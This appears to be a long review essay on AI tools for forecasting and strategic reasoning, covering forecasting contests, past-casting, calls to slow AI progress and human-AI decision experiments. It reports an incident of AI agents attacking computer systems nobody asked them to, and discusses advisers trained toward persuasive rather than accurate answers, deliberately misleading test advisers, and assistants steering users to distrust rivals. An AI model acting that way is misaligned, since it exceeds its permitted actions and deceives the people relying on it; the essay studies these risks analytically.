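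Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and has spent years building decision-analysis software, thinks existing technology could automate much high-level strategic thinking. The analysts he and his colleagues trust most work mainly from public information, so their advantage must come from careful analysis, which he thinks software can copy. He also says AI has become good at parts of coding that no automatic test settles, such as making a program easy for a colleague to maintain. Human strategists lack quick feedback too, so AI doesn't have to be very good to beat them. Gooen expects progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, with mediocre systems being useful for some things long before people fully trust them.

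Gooen's first argument only partly answers Dai, who doesn't claim that AI systems lack information. The two disagree about whether skill learned on questions with checkable answers carries over to questions without them. Coding is some evidence that it does, though even the untestable parts of a program are close to parts that developers can test. AI can more easily beat human strategists where they are poor, but beating them would not make its advice good enough to rely on.

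Finnveden proposes building the carry-over in stages. For forecasts a few days ahead, some AI systems could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others could forecast the answers, and others could check them the next day, which would supply plenty of training data. Forecasts one to twelve months ahead would supply fewer results, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work well. Beyond a year there would be no results to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, using what they learned from the medium-range forecasts to decide what good reasoning looks like.

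For this reason, Finnveden wants lessons that people can read and understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to mislead. If a 100,000-word prompt improves six-month forecasts and nobody understands why, there is little reason to expect it to improve ten-year forecasts. Even a lesson people understand may not carry over to longer forecasts, since the effects of a treaty, for example, can depend on kinds of events that no six-month question covers. If Dai is right, the market will be slow to supply good strategic advice. That leaves work for the field, but the field will be short of the same feedback.

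### Whether companies will build the tools anyway

Stuhlmüller asked his audience to consider whether all this would "happen automatically" as AI improves. If so, a philanthropist who funds a forecasting tool today is paying for something a general-purpose chatbot will include next year.

One version of this worry is what AI researchers call "the bitter lesson," that methods that exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods that encode human knowledge. A developer might program a forecasting tool to look up how often similar events have happened, then list arguments on each side, then combine them. Finnveden doubts that future systems will follow such fixed steps. They will probably still look up past events, but only when it helps, as a human forecaster does, and the developer's sequence would then be worthless. The other version is that large companies will do the same work with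 far more money. They already have strong reasons to build AI agents that can work for long periods or use ordinary software, so Finnveden advises leaving those to them.

That leaves work that becomes more useful as computing power grows and that companies have little reason to do. Automatic question-writing qualifies because more computing power means more questions. Another candidate is "past-casting", in which researchers train a model only on old data and have it forecast events that have since happened. A model trained only on data up to 1995 could make thirty-year forecasts that researchers could score today.

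Past-casting needs reliable dates, which are hard to get. A news site may update an old article with later information that gives away part of the answer. Finnveden describes a research team that dealt with this by using only a few websites where dates were easy to establish, which cut its system off from most of the web. Another approach is to train a model on data in chronological order and save copies along the way, so that each copy has been trained only on data up to a certain date. A company would have to commit to this before starting an expensive training run, so it would first need evidence from small models that the ordering does no harm.

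Experiments on people are the clearest case of work that cannot be postponed. Researchers can test a model's forecasts of the last three years by withholding information from that period, but people who lived through those years already know what happened. To learn whether an AI adviser improves people's two-year forecasts, researchers have to collect forecasts now and wait two years, however much computing power they have.

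So the reply to the objection works well for data, tests and slow experiments, but poorly for products. A larger company could copy most of what a start-up has if it only offers a better screen layout for the same underlying model. Finnveden says such a product can still help indirectly by showing AI companies and governments what is coming, but he isn't sure a demonstration would impress them more than general progress already does.

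Low demand for better reasoning tools may be a bigger problem than low supply. Forecasting methods that improve accuracy have existed for years without being widely adopted. Finnveden guesses that they are useful, but not useful enough for someone who uses them to outcompete an experienced professional who doesn't, and professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people already measure AI systems by numerical scores and because its advantage over experts will eventually be large. Gooen is less hopeful about the pace of adoption. In his experience, forecasting organisations have struggled to produce estimates that matter to a decision, and decision-makers often ignore those that do. If few customers pay for accuracy, companies may well neglect it, but a charity that builds an accurate tool faces the same lack of interest.

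### Whether people want accurate answers

In a comment on Forethought's 2026 essay, Oliver Sourbut suggests that motivation may be most of the problem. He treats good collective epistemics as roughly the product of how much people try to understand clearly and how well they can when they try.

A better reasoning tool adds little when people seldom try to be accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people try to be accurate 20% of the time when they judge a political claim, and succeed in half of those attempts. They then reason their way to the truth 10% of the time. A tool that raises the success rate of their attempts to 80% would bring this to 16%. Persuading them to try twice as often, without the tool, would bring it to 20%, and doing both would bring it to 32%.

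The rest of the time, on Sourbut's account, people use "tribal cognition", in which their statements and beliefs serve to maintain alliances. They fall back on it when they feel threatened, or when the truth is so hard to find that looking for it seems pointless. Fake videos can therefore do harm even if they fool no one, because a viewer who correctly concludes that she can't tell real footage from fake may stop checking and side with her friends.

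Tools could therefore affect motivation as well as ability. Sourbut thinks AI's main contribution would be a huge amount of clerical work: tracing where a claim came from, finding what it depends on and collecting the best arguments for and against it. If checking a crime statistic takes five seconds instead of an hour, more people may bother, and a politician who misquotes it is more likely to face questions. Finnveden's view that people choose the truth when the choice is clear supports this. But easier checking does not remove the threats that make people want allies more than facts, and fast economic change could produce many such threats.

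### Speeding up AI itself

Todd warns that some of these projects could advance AI in general, and this warning applies most to the subjects where AI reasons worst. Dai has asked whether anyone could make AI good at fields with little data without making it much more capable overall. People learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. A method that let AI learn philosophy from as few examples as people need would probably also help with designing weapons or the next generation of AI.

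Finnveden's answer is to choose projects by their side effects. Past-casting over a century would require models trained mostly on artificial text, because too little real text survives from before then. He does not recommend working on that training method, because it would be so useful for AI in general that it could do more harm than good by leaving less time to prepare. He suggests working instead on how to keep present-day knowledge from leaking into the artificial text, which matters mainly for past-casting.

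He is more enthusiastic about research into getting AI systems to share what they know. A model trained to predict share prices might develop a deep understanding of the economy, while its developers see only the prices it predicts. Drawing out that understanding would help people without requiring the model to learn anything new. It would also make an AI takeover harder, since AI systems could less easily surprise people with unknown abilities.

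In practice, it is hard to separate helping people understand AI from making AI stronger. Developers can use a benchmark for strategic advice to train AI that is better at strategy, and an AI company can use good forecasts to plan its own research. Finnveden also sees advantages in having such projects inside leading AI companies, where staff can use the newest models. But those companies are also best able to turn any general improvement into faster AI progress.

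### Slowing down instead

If AI progress is too fast, the most direct remedy is to slow it down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, calls for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

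Amodei proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Earlier calls to slow down made little sense to him, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. Most of the work he has in mind is technical, but he also wants time for public deliberation.

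In a second essay, published in November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

Even a modest slowdown needs many people to agree. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal, while President Trump rejected it and China dismissed it as Cold War tactics. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic regulation and extending it abroad later. It argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models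 to draw on. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly gives domestic regulation better odds than international restraint, but gives both poor odds.

Reasoning tools would be less urgent if a slowdown were easy to arrange. Suppose a government needs 18 months of ordinary work to understand a new kind of AI system but has only 12. A tool that makes the work 50% faster closes the gap, and so does a six-month delay. The delay also helps with things tools can't speed up, such as a parliamentary debate. But a government can adopt a tool without needing its rivals to agree.

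The two remedies also support each other. Forethought thinks many useful tools could run on existing models, so developers could keep improving them while progress on the most powerful models slowed. That would serve Stuhlmüller's aim, since people's understanding would start to catch up with their ability to act. Governments also need a shared view of the danger and a way to check that others are complying in order to agree on a slowdown, and good tools might help with both. Amodei asks what to do with the extra time. Besides doing safety research, people could use it to learn to make better decisions before the most powerful systems arrive.

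### When AI does the development work

If AI increasingly builds AI, it can also build reasoning tools. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) considers what this would change. Once AI systems can design products, write the software and run the experiments, anyone with enough computing power can supply the development effort that these tools now lack. Other constraints will then limit the tools.

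One is computing power, which would favour AI companies, governments and rich donors. Another is trust, because an excellent tool does no good if the people who need it don't use it. The third is ground truth, an independent way to tell a good answer from a bad one. AI systems write good code partly because developers can easily check whether it works. Human judges can stand in where there is no such check, but their time becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over other work.

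Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, and Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of both. Automation could remove this advantage by letting developers use computing power instead, which propagandists can buy as easily as anyone else.

Forethought recommends starting early on work that moves at human speed however good AI becomes, such as collecting people's judgements of what a wise decision looks like, or recording researchers' internal discussions so that a later system can learn from them. A team that starts recording only when the system is ready will have lost years of material. Starting this work early is a stronger answer to the objection that the tools will be built anyway than building any particular product, though it depends on guessing now what a future developer will need.

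### Epistemic misalignment

One of the two dangers that most worry Forethought is "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful reasoning tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth without their noticing. This could happen simply because developers trained the tool towards the wrong target, even if it isn't seeking power.

A government may have to decide whether a certain kind of AI system is conscious, and so whether it deserves legal protection. Forethought gives mistakes about this, in either direction, as an example of what could go wrong. No experiment settles the question, so the developers of an advisory tool might train it on ratings from philosophers and officials, who score each explanation for how much it clarifies. Some explanations would score well because they are right, and others because they are neat, confident and close to what the raters already thought. Training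 would reinforce both kinds. After many rounds, the ratings would be excellent, but the advice might have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The developers couldn't tell, because they would be measuring only the ratings.

If an AI judge replaces the raters, the same problem arises in training the judge. Suppose the first judge is right in 90% of cases, and each new judge keeps 95% of the previous one's correct verdicts and corrects none of its mistakes. The tenth successor is then right in only about 54% of cases. Accuracy would rise if later judges corrected earlier mistakes instead, but on a question with no ground truth, the developers would have trouble telling whether accuracy was rising or falling.

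Finnveden suggests using forecasts one to twelve months ahead to test indirectly whether people can spot misleading AI advice on questions that never resolve. One team would train an AI adviser to be as subtly misleading as possible, and the researchers would see whether people who took its advice noticed. If people made terrible forecasts and suspected nothing, we shouldn't assume that they would notice misleading advice on questions that never resolve. If they did notice, the result would be less informative, because people might catch bad advice about next year's inflation and still miss bad advice about consciousness.

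### Trust lock-in

The other danger is trust lock-in, in which users keep trusting a tool because it is already established, whether or not it deserves their trust. This can happen even when some people know that a better tool exists, whereas in epistemic misalignment nobody can tell that the tool is bad.

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a short piece of speculative fiction set in 2028, shows how this could happen. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement use a reasoning assistant called DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle use one with the views of a fairly ordinary citizen. The most accurate assistant, DR-BAYSIAN, is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, though some academics and hedge funds use it. Intellectuals publish evaluations showing it is the best, but hardly anyone else notices, and DR-MAGA has become very good at making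 its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, the users start letting their assistants bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN's supporters win at first, but their advantage shrinks as the others improve. The assistants then compete for undecided people, because money spent on them has much more effect than money spent on believers. Most people with significant resources end up permanently attached to one assistant and leave more and more decisions to it.

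The story shows how measuring tools might not be enough, since the best tool loses even though the measurements are correct. It is not evidence that any of this will happen. People might behave differently where a bad answer quickly costs them money, as it does for the hedge funds in the story. But a voter with a mistaken view of trade policy suffers almost no personal harm from it, and may lose friends by giving it up.

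Trust lock-in can also happen without partisan intent. Forethought thinks it more likely that an early but mediocre tool wins users before better ones exist, then recommends itself and talks down its rivals because this helps its maker's business. To make bad tools easier to displace, Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves. Organisations with little money could publish evaluations, which cost less than building a tool. Finnveden suggests a law against paying for a favourable slant. Under such a law, Walmart could run its own chatbot to praise its shops, but it could not pay OpenAI to have ChatGPT praise them.

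Forethought also recommends getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they are not yet very good. Early adoption could create the kind of trust that is hard to dislodge. Forethought replies that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it may be bad if the people who worry about lock-in leave that advantage to others. This reply is convincing for forecasting, where a cautious developer can point to a record of accurate predictions, but less so for questions with no ground truth, where the developer has no such record and is no better able than a rival to prove its tool's worth.

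## Forecasting contests: AI systems against people

Forecasting is the easiest area in which a developer can show that a tool finds the truth, because the Brier score measures how close each forecast came to what happened, whether a person or an AI system made the forecast. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs contests for AI systems, points out that a system can't score well by repeating something from its training data, as it might on an ordinary AI test, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

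### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models with extra software that takes them through a series of steps. The simplest are the bots Metaculus runs itself to compare models. To forecast whether OpenAI will file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026, such a bot works roughly like this:

1. A search service collects recent news about the question and summarises it.
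2. The model notes how much time is left and what the outcome would be if nothing changed.
3. It describes one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could turn out to be yes.
4. It gives a probability. Its instructions remind it that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.
5. The software repeats the forecast five times and combines the results.

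Many forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If 4 of the last 20 companies with such plans filed within three months, 20% is a reasonable starting point, which forecasters can adjust up or down based on the news. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with the forecasting company Preseen, calls this kind of research AI's main advantage. People often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take them a week, while an AI system can do it in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

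Combining several runs of a model helps because its answers vary, and random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Errors that every run shares remain, but software can correct those that are errors of calibration. If events that the model gives a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time, the software can report 80% whenever the model gives 90%. This requires a long record of resolved forecasts, and the correction can mislead if the next questions are of a different kind.

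Halawi, Zhang, Yueh-Han and Steinhardt presented an early AI forecaster in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). According to Finnveden's August 2024 analysis for Forethought, its developers trained a model on passages of reasoning that had led to good forecasts. Newer systems divide up the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes one by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on each, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

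### Bots against professionals

Metaculus's tournament series, FutureEval, offers the fairest comparison because people and bots answer the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten "Pro" forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their past accuracy and clear explanations, answered 99 of these questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

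Metaculus compared the combined forecast of the ten Pros with that of ten leading bots. On yes-or-no questions, the combined forecast was the median of the team's probabilities. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on questions the Pros hadn't answered. Choosing them by their results on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those.

When the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

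100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. For example, if the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the Pros gave it 70%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15.4. The table gives the bot team's average score in each season with Pros.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
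|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave a 70% chance to what actually happened, the bots typically gave it about 57%. A score of −1.25 means the bots typically gave it about 69%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the latest season, which had 274 bots and again ten Pros. If the two teams had been equally good, there would have been a more than 90% chance of a gap at least as large as that summer's.

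With only 99 questions, the spring interval allows for bots that were a little worse than the Pros or slightly better, so these results don't prove that the teams were equal. Metaculus reports that the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average therefore depended heavily on a few questions where one team was badly wrong.

Individual Pros still had an advantage over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Teams of bots narrowed the gap, but only when their members were good, because averaging reduces random errors but also includes the forecasts of weak members. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

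### How much the tool adds to the model

The tournaments also test premise 3, that tools differ in how far they help people reach the truth. Such differences are hardest to show between tools that run on the same model. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Each pair shared a model, but one bot used the standard setting and the other reasoned for longer. The bot that reasoned for longer did better in every pair. The source of news mattered less, since chance could explain most of the differences among eleven bots that used the same model with different search set-ups.

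Outside developers' bots have pulled ahead of Metaculus's simple bots. The best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn, and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. After the autumn tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers and concluded that the software around a model matters much more once everyone uses leading models. The spring rankings are weaker evidence for this, because most of the top developers who answered that season's survey also used a newer model than the best simple bot.

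An advantage from software may not last long. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. If so, a developer who wants a lasting effect has to keep improving the tool or work on questions that general models handle badly. Finnveden similarly warns about products that more computing power will make obsolete.

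### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench also includes forecasts from the general public. All the questions have yes-or-no answers. Some, which the institute calls market questions, come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or forecast them. Software generates the others from databases of information such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

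In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. Cassi's system, the best of them, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. A p-value of 0.14 is too high to rule out equal accuracy, but it is weak evidence for it. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

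Database questions suit AI systems because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. In an early ranking on these questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. Market questions more often concern one-off events, so the institute gave more weight to Cassi's system having overtaken the superforecasters' median on those too.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical method to compare them with AI systems that answer questions today. It concedes that the method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. People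 may also forecast better now than in 2024, if only because they have better AI tools.

The comparison may be too hard on AI. A reader commenting on an earlier Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed out that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is typically more accurate than any one member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

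The market questions have a more serious problem, which is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and this can be read as a probability. An entrant can submit that price without any research and do as well as the market. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that some entrants go further and fetch the latest price just before they submit.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked how many forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were given. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, if 527 forecasters only matched the price, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

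Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price. Either could have copied the price or reached the same probability through independent research, so their close results on market questions are poor evidence of how well they would forecast without a market. A ministry that wants to know whether a new drug rule will cause shortages next winter, for example, will rarely have a market price to start from.

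Trading profits are weak evidence against Dominus. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on $100,000 of bets, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But traders can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores entrants across many questions, including those where the price is right. Traders who lose everything also seldom make the news, so a few big winners are poor evidence of how AI forecasters do in general.

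### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a season of the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In the spring season, Preseen's system had come third, according to Telling the Future.

The cup is a weaker test than FutureEval. It is open to the public, and as the Hindustan Times points out, the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. With hundreds of entrants, luck can also decide who comes first. The scoring rewards forecasters for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which probably helps a bot that can check the news every few hours. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches, even though Preseen was among the successful entrants.

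The winning entry shows that a good AI forecaster can cost little to build. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This supports premise 5, that developers can build useful tools now, but it weakens the case that forecasting tools need a charity's money.

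### What the questions leave out

Live contests avoid the leaked answers that make it hard to test a system on past events. They also supply new questions, which are needed to tell whether a system has improved. The Hindustan Times article describes start-ups that give their systems snapshots of old data and run the same questions repeatedly with different instructions. This is a good way to learn, but after a hundred attempts, the best instructions may just happen to suit those questions.

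Contests also favour questions whose answers can be settled clearly. Organisers can ask what petrol will cost in April because an official agency publishes the price, but it is harder to ask whether a law will damage trust in the courts, since people would disagree about the answer afterwards. Even with careful selection, Metaculus had to cancel 30 of its 327 spring questions. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, suggests in its *Request for Proposals* using AI to break vague questions into measurable ones that are closer to what decision-makers want to know. A question about trust in the courts might become several about survey results, appeals and unpaid fines. Forecasters could then score well even if those were poor measures of trust.

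The selection of questions also affects how impressive a score is. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. Someone who knew only this in advance and gave every event a 33% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.22, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Comparing forecasters on the same questions, as the Pro tournament does, removes this advantage.

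Decisions often depend on conditional questions, such as what will happen to crime if a city hires more police. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before his post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

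Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose cities hire more police when they expect crime to rise. Crime may then be higher in the cities that hired, and a good forecaster would predict this, even though the new officers prevented some crime. A mayor deciding whether to hire needs to know what hiring would change. That is a causal question, and its answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes.

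### Short, medium and long horizons

The contests also test forecasts only a few months ahead. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved by May, and the cup's horizon is four months. Finnveden's analysis for Forethought divides forecasts into short (a few days ahead), medium (one to twelve months) and long (more than a year). The contests cover the short range and the early part of the medium range.

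The three horizons differ in how much a developer can learn from results. A developer gets 52 rounds of results a year from one-week forecasts, two from six-month forecasts, and none from ten-year forecasts until a decade has passed and the model is long obsolete. Asking thousands of ten-year questions at once helps less than their number suggests, because a single war or financial crisis could decide hundreds of them.

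This is why Finnveden expects developers to train the systems differently at each horizon. Short-range questions produce plenty of results, so a model can learn habits that work even if nobody can describe them. At medium range, developers would tell different systems to use different strategies, check that they did, and train later models to use the strategies that worked. Beyond a year, developers could train only on past-casting and people's opinions of the reasoning.

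Nobody knows how well success over four months carries over to ten years. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The best forecasters are therefore good partly because they can predict further ahead, and short contests barely test this. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still helps over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

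### Delegated forecasts and premise 2

According to Premise 2, unassisted decisions will stop being competitive. The contests mainly compare forecasts delegated to AI with human ones. On short questions with clear answers, the best AI systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters. In February 2026, the median superforecaster surveyed expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI matched that score within months, though it may not have beaten it yet.

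Some of the human forecasters probably had help from AI. Top forecasters already use it for research, and Riviere treats his company's system as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. If the Pros of 2026 did the same, the bots nearly matched people using AI, and people without it would presumably have done worse.

AI forecasts that are only as accurate as human ones can still be preferable because they cost less. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes up to a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An insurer that needs 500 forecasts a month can't afford to buy them from people and would previously have gone without most of them, so cheap AI forecasts may replace guesswork more often than they replace superforecasters.

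Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting has held so far. The Pros were still slightly ahead in the summer tournament, which covered many subjects besides politics. If people are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots' scores against the Pros should stay near zero as the models improve. Clearly positive scores over several seasons would support Alexander, who doubts that people are close to that limit.

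The contests measured how accurate forecasts were, but none tested whether anyone made better decisions after seeing them. A forecast is only one part of a decision. A health minister who learns that an outbreak has a 30% chance of reaching the capital still has to weigh the harm of closing schools against the harm of the disease, and may ignore the forecast. Coefficient Giving separates accuracy from relevance, because even an accurate forecast may not tell anyone what to do. If a candidate's chance of winning rises from 45% to 60%, most organisations have no reason to change their plans.

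## Controlled experiments: people deciding with and without AI

Suppose a person gets 70% of a set of questions right, an AI system gets 80%, and the person using the system gets 76%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI helps the person but would do better alone.

The pair's score depends on the questions where the two disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 100 questions both are right on 56, only the person is right on 14, only the AI is right on 24, and neither is right on 6. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would score 94. This person accepts the AI's answer on 10 of the 24 questions where only the AI is right, and keeps their own on 10 of the 14 where only they are right. With the 56 that both get right, the pair scores 76.

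This person loses 14 points by rejecting good advice (under-reliance) and 4 points by following bad advice (over-reliance). Telling them to trust the AI more would reduce the first loss but increase the second.

To measure the effect of AI help, researchers assign people at random to work with or without it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI caused the difference. To test for synergy as well as augmentation, researchers must also score the AI alone, and most don't.

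### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that scored people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the review converted each result into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, and adjusted slightly for small samples. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 marks.

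On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. On these tasks, the pairs scored 0.27 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 higher. That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

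The results also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the person was better, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team in the review ran the same experiment with different tasks. People got 55% right when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. People got 81% right when identifying birds, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. This would explain both results, though they didn't test it directly.

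The experiments in that review date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most used older AI systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, which includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found the same basic pattern with more capable AI. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. But in the 171 results where researchers also scored the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

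AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the newer review. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain undetected. The estimate of synergy also relies on fewer than one in ten of the results, and experimenters may be more likely to measure how the AI performs on its own when they expect it to do well. Effects also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular tool would perform.

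### Doctors' diagnoses

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

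The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The doctors could consult a system that did much better than they did, but gained little from it. They may not have known how to prompt it well, whereas the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

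Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem by changing how doctors and AI work together. They showed 70 doctors how to paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4, which removed most of the need for skilful questions. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. Doctors in the other group wrote down their own answers first and pasted them in with the case. The AI then summarised where its answers and the doctor's agreed and disagreed, and commented on both.

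Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it after answering on their own scored 82%. The second group's initial answers scored 75%, which served as the comparison score for doctors without AI, so some of that group's improvement could have come from looking at the case again. The AI's opinion may also have been less than fully independent. The system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A doctor who started with the wrong diagnosis could therefore get a second opinion that partly repeated it.

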